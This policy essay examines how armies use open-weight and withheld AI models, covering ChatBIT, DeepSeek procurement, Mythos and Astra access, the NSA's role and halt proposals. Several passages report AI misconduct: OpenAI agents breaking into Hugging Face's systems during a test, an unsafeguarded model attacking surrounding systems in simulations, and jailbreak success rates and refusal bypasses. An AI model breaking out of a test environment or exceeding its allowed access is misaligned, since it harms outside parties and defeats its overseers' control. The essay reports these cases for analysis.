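
ChatBIT's quality is hard to judge. Its developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, and it scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how many words and phrases in an answer match those in a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue will tend to use the expected phrases whether or not its advice is sound. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. News reports also cited 90% of GPT-4's performance,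 but Cheung makes clear that this claim was about Vicuna. No independent test of ChatBIT has appeared, and its developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Two Chinese arms makers experimented with Llama 2. Researchers at the aircraft manufacturer AVIC used it to choose general settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made adjustments from moment to moment. In a simulation, the combination scored about 25% to 31% higher on the researchers' own measure of success. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for ground forces, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in exercises. The work was plainly military, but it was all research and doesn't show that the PLA has used Llama in operations.

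### Meta's licence

Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the rule because the PLA already had the model and was unlikely to obey an American company's licence. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, also describes enforcement as a challenge once a model is public.

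Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American military users. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that government agencies working on national security and their contractors could use it. ClearanceJobs' *Meta Opens the Door to AI Innovation for U.S. Government* (2024) lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the companies involved. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the offer to more allies.

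Meta had probably been preparing the announcement before the Reuters report, since it already had many partners to name. Clegg presented the decision as part of a contest with China over whose open models the world would use. Meyer (2024) connected the decision to a dispute about what counts as open-source AI. American export rules can apply to open encryption software unless its developer lets people pass it on without restriction. Meta would not have welcomed the same rule for AI, because its own licence contained restrictions.

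Until November 2024, Meta's ban on military use of Llama mainly affected people who respected it. A careful American contractor had a reason to avoid the model, while researchers at a Chinese military academy used it anyway. Ralph Merkle's argument that restrictions hold back only the responsible fits this licence better than most of the other cases, because Meta could not monitor users or stop them. When Meta dropped the ban for US forces, it opened the way to more military use of Llama, so in this case military work expanded because a restriction ended.

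### Who sells AI to the PLA

Unlike research papers, purchase records show what an army is willing to pay for. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown's CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and they looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

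McFaul and colleagues sorted these repeat winners by how they described themselves. A company that reported state ownership counted as state-owned. Universities and research institutes formed a second group, except institutes belonging to state companies. Any company that did not report state ownership was a "nontraditional vendor". If a subsidiary named its parent organisation, its contracts counted towards the parent's total.

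| | Repeat winners | Contracts | Contracts per winner | Total disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | 10 | $242.9 million |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 8 | $43.4 million |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 3 | $100.8 million |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average value of the state companies' contracts and the share of those contracts that had no published value.

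Nontraditional vendors make up 72% of the repeat winners, but state companies and defence-linked research institutions hold eleven of the top fifteen places. This is because hundreds of small companies won a few contracts each, while a few very large organisations won dozens. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company with hundreds of subsidiaries, won 90, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20. State companies' contracts were also larger, averaging about $750,000 against $170,000 for nontraditional vendors, and state companies received about 63% of the disclosed money.

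Nontraditional vendors can have ties to the state or experience in military work. iFlytek Digital used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, which has helped the government build surveillance systems, and iFlytek executives were the main beneficiaries when iFlytek Digital changed hands in 2021. A former fighter aircraft designer founded Sichuan Tengden, another nontraditional vendor, which received money from provincial governments and sold the PLA a combat drone. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

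The study shows that many companies and universities with civilian customers or students take military contracts when nobody has restricted their civil work. Nankai University and East China Normal University, which an Australian register of Chinese universities rates as low-risk, both won several. Military contracts can offer better profit margins than civilian sales, and a company that performs well may be invited to bid for work that the PLA does not advertise. The study does not measure how much the PLA uses open-weight models. Its definition of AI includes drones, virtual reality and data collection, and it does not record which models the suppliers used.

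This business is growing. The PLA published 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a 20% increase. McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which does not match their totals. They are unsure whether the government's policy of military-civil fusion caused the wide range of suppliers.

### Requests for DeepSeek

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) also examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA made before choosing suppliers, over the same two years. The PLA wanted software to find submarines, recognise targets using several kinds of sensor, produce fake videos and help commanders make decisions. Budgets were mostly small and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of widespread experimentation. They found no requests for major weapons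 systems.

Some of the requests asked for DeepSeek's open-weight models. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, did not meet this requirement. Because the weights are open, an older company can bid for the contract instead and install DeepSeek's model itself.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents that named DeepSeek over six months in 2025, a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker whose machines mainly use Huawei's processors and AI chips. A contractor like this can build a military system on DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's help.

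Chinese military researchers like DeepSeek because it needs relatively little computing power, which matters to an army with limited access to American chips. They hope to run versions of it on drones and other equipment that may lose contact with headquarters when an enemy jams its signals. A senior aircraft designer at AVIC has said his team already uses DeepSeek for research.

Other PLA experts are more doubtful. They report that one version sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also complain that the tests are too small to prove much and that results are hard to reproduce when the network is under strain. Cheung and Lau describe adoption as still in its early stages.

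Requests and awards show that the PLA was interested in a product or ordered it, but, as with the chip records, they don't prove that the product worked or that soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell. The public records also leave out secret purchases. They may exaggerate the role of small private companies, because the PLA seems to advertise partly to reach suppliers it does not already know, and has less reason to advertise work for the state companies that have always built its weapons. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check CSET's reading of them.

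### Open models in the American armed forces

American forces and their suppliers use open-weight models too. Scale AI trained a version of Llama 3, called Defense Llama, for national-security work. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, the model can help plan military operations and analyse an enemy's vulnerabilities. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* describes an Army pilot project with Meta to speed up routine repairs.

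OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, notes strong interest from the armed forces and defence contractors. They saw a chance to have secure systems that they could adapt and run offline.

But the Pentagon can also buy closed models from willing companies. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its main AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini, for unclassified work. Companies will also supply closed models for classified work, as the replacement of Claude showed. Open models give American forces more choice, but they are not the only way for those forces to get AI.

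Much less is public about other armies. Meta has given allied governments permission to use Llama for defence, but that does not show how many do.

### What an army gains from a downloaded model

An army can use a downloaded model without the developer's consent. It can run the model on a closed network, train it to stop refusing certain tasks and keep it indefinitely. The army needs no contract with the developer, so the developer's employees have no deal to protest against and its managers have no limits to negotiate. The Pentagon's main fears about Claude would not arise with a model the Pentagon could modify itself.

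*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) mentions reports from 2025 that Meta might not release its next leading model openly. Such a decision would affect only what armies can download later, and those that have already downloaded Llama would still have it.

However, an army can also run a closed-weight model on a closed network. The Pentagon ran Claude on its own systems, out of Anthropic's sight. An army with a cooperative supplier can therefore have much the same secrecy with a closed model as with an open one. It also gets technical support and probably a better model, since open models usually lag behind the best closed ones.

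Open release helps a military most when the developer would refuse to sell to it. The PLA is in that position with Meta. The Pentagon would be too if all the leading American companies refused the same kind of work, as some of their employees proposed in February 2026. It could then adapt an open model, so a joint refusal would deny it only the capabilities that the best closed models have and open ones lack.

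### Would armies have built their own?

After the Reuters report, the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) questioned whether it mattered. One reason for scepticism is that a Chinese military laboratory that wanted a small language model in 2024 had domestic alternatives to Llama. Alibaba released its first open-weight Qwen models in 2023, the same year as Llama, and by 2025 PLA units were asking for DeepSeek. On this view, Meta's release saved the PLA some months of work on a few experiments. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists worked so closely with American ones.

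Some Chinese models benefited from Meta's openness. DeepSeek used Llama and Qwen models as the basis for smaller versions of its R1 model. If American companies had published nothing, Chinese developers would probably still have built capable models, but more slowly. The length of that delay is unknown, but it matters more than how good ChatBIT was.

The argument is also much weaker for countries without companies like Alibaba or DeepSeek. Most defence ministries could not afford to train a leading model, but a small team can adapt a published one. If the United States and China both kept their models closed, most other armies would have to ask one of them for access. Open release reduces that dependence, so over time it may spread military AI to more countries, even if it does little for the two strongest.

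Chinese companies now publish more of their leading models than American companies do. Luong reports that this has helped them attract users and improve their models quickly despite having less compute, and that the government supports it. She leaves open whether they chose to publish or had to because American controls limited their chips. If the controls did contribute, then restricting China's AI industry led it to publish more of its models, while the PLA's access to good models improved.

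Open release has also led to a lot of work outside the military. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Nobody has sorted them into civil and military, and an army would seldom publish its own, but very few are likely to be weapons projects. Openness may therefore increase the amount of military AI work while keeping its share of all AI work low, because it makes both civil and military work cheaper.

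### What outsiders can see

Cascio also expected publication to help people find faults and build defences. When an army uses an open-weight model, researchers and armies in other countries can download the same model, measure how often it gives wrong answers and look for ways to deceive it. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese analysts worry that open code could expose weaknesses to an enemy. In response, supporters of using DeepSeek widely have proposed extra security checks. The worry could make commanders more cautious, or lead them to build closed models of their own.

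Outsiders can test only the published model. Further training may remove some of its faults and add new ones, and the finished system will also depend on secret data and other software. Foreign researchers can't learn from Llama alone whether ChatBIT, which was built on it, gives good advice.

Foreigners learned about ChatBIT because its developers published a paper, and about the PLA's interest in DeepSeek because the PLA advertised for suppliers. Open weights did not reveal that the PLA was using these models, because a developer has no reliable way of knowing what people do with a model they have downloaded. If the PLA stopped publishing such papers and notices, it could go on using open models and outsiders would know much less about it.

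## Withholding the strongest models: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can choose who uses the model, which Meta could no longer do once it had published Llama's weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that were unusually good at breaking into computers, to give defenders a head start on attackers. But intelligence agencies both defend computer systems and break into them, so a model reserved for defenders may still be used for attacks.

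OpenAI had tried something similar in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which customers could use only over the internet. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described this approach as "structured access", in which people can use a model but not copy it, and the developer controls who can use it and what they may do with it. Unlike staged release, which only delays publication, structured access can continue indefinitely.

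### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws in software because it is good at understanding and changing software. According to the company, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that Anthropic held the model back to give the software industry time to prepare.

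Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

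Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. By then, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. This count is Anthropic's own and does not show how many of the flaws were repaired.

Unauthorised users got around the restriction at least once, reaching Mythos through a contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. Adding partners gives more defenders access to the model, but also creates more places where unauthorised users could get in.

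### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much more widely and withheld only its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them without human help.
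- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new ways into both.

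OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful requests and added software that looks for misuse. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals, although the other safeguards might have stopped those attempts. Anthropic's method does not depend on refusals in this way, because most people cannot use Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's method lets many more people use its model for ordinary work.

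OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work. It did not name the testers or mention any government body among them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to admit more customers as well as a safety reason to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the restriction, but much less is public about Astra's privileged users than about Mythos's.

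### The government's access to Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence service, was among the early users of Mythos Preview. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported this on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources. The Pentagon was already trying to cut Anthropic off by then. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were also using the model. Most organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws, but Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

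The *Financial Times* later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model. One person close to the work told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the NSA had used it in a live operation. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

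If the report is right, part of the military began using a model for offensive work soon after its developer judged it too dangerous to sell to the public. This would be militarisation, although it broke neither of the limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon.

Government defenders used the model as well. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites an American official who said the model had found weaknesses in secret government systems. The NSA had been using it since April at the latest, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, had to wait longer. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that CISA had received full access about a week earlier and still lacked clear guidance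 from the White House.

The government also restricted access itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, even one living in the United States, could use its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Less than two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), which shows that intelligence agencies do not always keep a model when civilians lose it.

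### Does restricted release keep a model out of military hands?

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly, the NSA could still have used it, but so could the PLA and criminal gangs, at least until Anthropic found and blocked them. The restricted release gave the NSA access and kept out most of the others. It probably reduced total military use but raised the military share of all use. At least one of the roughly fifty early users was military, while almost none of the civilian public had access.

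Most early users were civilian companies, but some also supply the armed forces. TechSpot notes that by May the Pentagon had signed major AI agreements with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all launch partners in Project Glasswing. The three companies received Mythos to protect widely used software, and there is no public evidence that they used it for military customers. Restricted release still gave large companies with government business a tool that smaller competitors and most governments could not buy.

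The defensive and offensive uses partly conflict. Once a partner repairs a flaw and the owner of a foreign network installs the repair, the NSA can no longer use that flaw to enter the network. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying, and it published the rules in 2017. It has not disclosed how many of the flaws that Mythos found for it have gone through this process, or with what result.

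Restricted release may also encourage other countries to develop military AI. If Chinese officials read that the NSA has a model for entering Chinese networks and that China cannot buy it, they have good reason to fund a similar one. A public release would have given China the model, but it would also have enabled many more people to carry out the same attacks. There is no public evidence yet that either government changed its plans because Anthropic withheld Mythos.

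### A review process that the White House did not publish

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the NSA a formal role in reviewing new models but created no mandatory licence. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, War and Homeland Security secretaries were to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary process for developers. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it.

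The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order could have given this job to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the 30 days come before even the developer's trusted partners get the model, and the government helps choose those partners. An intelligence agency inside the Pentagon may therefore see the strongest civilian models before almost anyone outside the companies, and officials can influence who sees them next.

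Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials then told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework for these reviews. Companies outside the meeting worried that they knew too little about the process to volunteer for it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

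Keeping the test itself secret is defensible. Developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry the government most. But these reasons do not justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. Outsiders could learn how officials choose trusted partners, or what they may do with a model during the 30 days, without seeing the test questions.

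A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, offers another explanation. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. That head start could help with both cyberattack and defence, which a government would want to keep private. This is a columnist's interpretation, but it fits the NSA's role in the order.

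*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that some members of Congress had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures. Their criticism has not led to a law. *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation when Trump received AI executives at the White House on 29 September.

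Civilian oversight may have weakened since then. The Commerce Department has an independent centre for AI testing and standards. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

These arrangements support the argument that secrecy keeps outsiders from objecting to military work. Google's employees could protest against Project Maven only after they learned about it, and legislators similarly need to know about the NSA's pre-release use of a model before they can object to it. But the government chose this secrecy, and no ban or public campaign had driven the developers towards the NSA.

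### Models that never leave the company

A company can also keep a model for its own use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that companies might use their most capable systems only internally for long periods, above all to speed up AI research. Laws and companies' safety procedures often focus on a product's release, and outsiders may not know that an unreleased system exists.

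Apollo Research described two dangers. A system with aims its developers did not intend could gain influence over later systems while helping to build them. A company could also use its private lead in AI to gain great economic and political power before any government noticed. Apollo Research proposed that companies extend their safety rules to internal use and tell selected outsiders, including governments, more about what they are running.

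An incident in July 2026 supports its claim that danger can begin before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI then barred its strongest models from any job in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, and gradually restored this work under stricter controls. In later simulations of the same kind of test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The public learned of the incident because it had a victim outside the company, and a similar failure confined to OpenAI's own computers might never have become known.

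The American review process may miss purely internal models, because developers offer the government access before a release and these models have no release date. A developer could also easily share one quietly with an intelligence agency. Apollo Research's remedy is for companies to report more to the government, but because the leading reviewer is the NSA, this would bring the models closer to the military while making them less hidden from the state.

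### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 model of a race between AI developers, examined openness more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good. When a developer publishes its methods and code, others can use them at almost no extra cost, products become cheaper, and researchers can build on one another's work. The developer earns less from its inventions, but publishing helps it attract scientists who want recognition.

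The long-term effects of openness are less clear, because it could aggravate one problem and help with another. Developers of very advanced AI would have to make it do what they intended, which might take time. If everyone has the same methods and code, no developer will be far ahead, and one that stops to take precautions may lose its lead, as in the 2013 model. The other problem, a political one, is that whoever controls the system might use it for their own benefit. Openness could reduce this danger by making it harder for one company or government to get a monopoly.

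Bostrom was more favourable to openness about goals and safety techniques. If a developer publishes what it wants its system to do, people can object before it is too late, and rivals learn little that would help them catch up. Sharing safety techniques can make every project less dangerous. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, because competitors might learn from it that they need to hurry.

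Anthropic and OpenAI roughly followed this advice in 2026 by describing their models' dangers and safeguards without releasing the weights. The White House did the reverse when it asked developers to show it their models but kept its own criteria secret. Bostrom's analysis is therefore consistent with withholding a dangerous model, but it does not support hiding how officials review the model or what they want it for. The political problem he describes also becomes more serious if one of the few groups with access is an agency that carries out cyberattacks.

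### Marginal risk and published weights

Other researchers doubt that withholding models prevents much harm. Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn’t improve security* summarises a 2024 article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues. They argued that regulators should ask about marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For many kinds of misuse, they found little evidence of added danger. A model can write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, but the main obstacle is getting past browsers, operating systems and email services, which block much of what such messages try to install. They warned that restriction would also slow innovation, increase secrecy and concentrate power in a few companies.

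The same test gives a different result for Mythos Preview. Bommasani and colleagues were writing about models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which offered attackers little they could not get elsewhere. In April 2026, no published model was known to find undiscovered flaws as well as Mythos Preview did. For that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Publishing the weights then would have added a real danger. Once an open model can do the same things, withholding Mythos Preview will prevent very little, but the drawbacks that Bommasani and colleagues described will remain.

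Export controls can't do much about a model that is already public. Khawam points out that the developer has lost control of the weights by then, so export controls can only work earlier. A government can stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad, or limit access to chips. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. The American government also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its model in China.

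The directive of 12 June applied to models that were still on Anthropic's computers, where they could be controlled. Even there, its restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans. There is also a legal question about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights.

### How long withholding helps

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how soon open-weight models reach the cyber abilities of the best closed ones. It concentrated on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for someone with a general technical background to those for specialists with over ten years' experience. It also tested the models in simulated company networks, where a model must link many steps into a complete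 attack. One network had about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months comes from these results. But DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated attack, where it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best even then. In similar tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

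Applied to the models of 2026, the two ranges give these rough dates for an open equivalent:

| Model | Announced or released | If the lag is 4–7 months | If the lag is 6–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to July 2027 |

The dates for Mythos Preview may be too early. AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent large jumps as quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July, almost four months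 after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may help explain the gap. If so, withholding a model could lengthen the lag as well as take advantage of it. Foreign developers cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot access, and a model that refuses to discuss cyberattacks gives them little to learn from on that subject.

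Defenders with early access can look for flaws in their own software, check which ones are serious, write fixes and send them to users. A few months is enough for a browser that updates itself, but may be too short for a hospital or power company whose equipment cannot easily be switched off. Organisations that get access late have less time. If an open equivalent of Mythos Preview had arrived four to seven months after the announcement, CISA would have had only about two to five months from the day it got full access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defence, both of which they can begin without access to any withheld model.

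When the open models caught up, attackers would have access to capable models that rarely refuse requests and cost less to use. GLM-5.2 rarely refused AISI's tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but repeating the request was enough to get round this. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the closed model it matched cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. However, AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended company.

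The lag is also a poor guide to when a powerful state will catch up. China's armed forces could obtain a closed Chinese model before anyone published its weights, or steal an American one. Withholding a model may therefore delay the strongest states by less than AISI's estimate. It may delay armies that depend on downloaded models by more, since they also need people who can adapt the model to their own work.

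AISI tested only cyber abilities and warned against applying its result to other abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap for general abilities, four to eight months, but that is an average, and the gap may differ widely between fields. Cybersecurity is also unusual because a few months of work can permanently remove a weakness, while developing a vaccine or a new way to detect a biological threat usually takes longer. A navy that wants AI to recognise submarines needs its own sonar recordings more than the newest general model, so withholding Mythos or Astra would hardly delay it.

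## A proposed international halt and the risk of covert projects

When Anthropic and OpenAI withhold a model, they delay its spread by months, because other developers keep building their own. Advocates of an international halt want every country to stop at once, with nobody allowed to build AI much more capable than today's until researchers know how to make it safe. Every restriction on AI to date has been much narrower. Critics who warn of secret military laboratories also have this kind of halt in mind.

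### The proposals

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 used, and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with only a few chips could not easily break the training limit.

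Researchers also make progress by finding methods that need less computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains that the draft would therefore ban research likely to advance the most capable general models. The ban might extend to the design of better AI chips. It might also cover methods of training one model across many sites, because these methods would make the agreement harder to check. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models.

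A halt of this kind would stop new frontier models, but armies could presumably keep using existing ones to search drone video or choose targets. It would limit how capable military AI could become but do little to reduce how much armies use it now.

Some leaders of AI companies have proposed a slowdown instead of a halt. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Some laboratory staff were more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days earlier, warning that AI could kill all humans.

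A slowdown gives developers less reason to hide than a ban does, because they can keep working in the open. But it would achieve less if the danger is as great as MIRI believes.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of a halt think nobody could control a superintelligence, so it would not matter which country built one. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, had earlier proposed with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. In November he came close to the supporters' view. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he now finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He asked researchers to leave their "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and went further, calling on Congress to pause advanced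 AI development and ban superintelligence.

The Trump administration assumes the opposite, that the main danger is a rival with better AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American laboratories' lead "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). If he is right, a halt would give up that protection. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also says people must watch it carefully.

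China supports international rules in general but has not endorsed a halt. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and is willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

A limit on the largest training runs might barely affect a small company that adapts existing models, and it would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead. But a small developer that hoped to train a leading model of its own could never catch up. Inspections would also cost a company with fifty employees proportionally more than Google. Opponents of a pause therefore suspect that it would protect the companies already in front, and the Daily Wire made much the same complaint about Bernie Sanders's proposal.

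### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China made AI part of their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Expectations for that month's presidential summit in Washington were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

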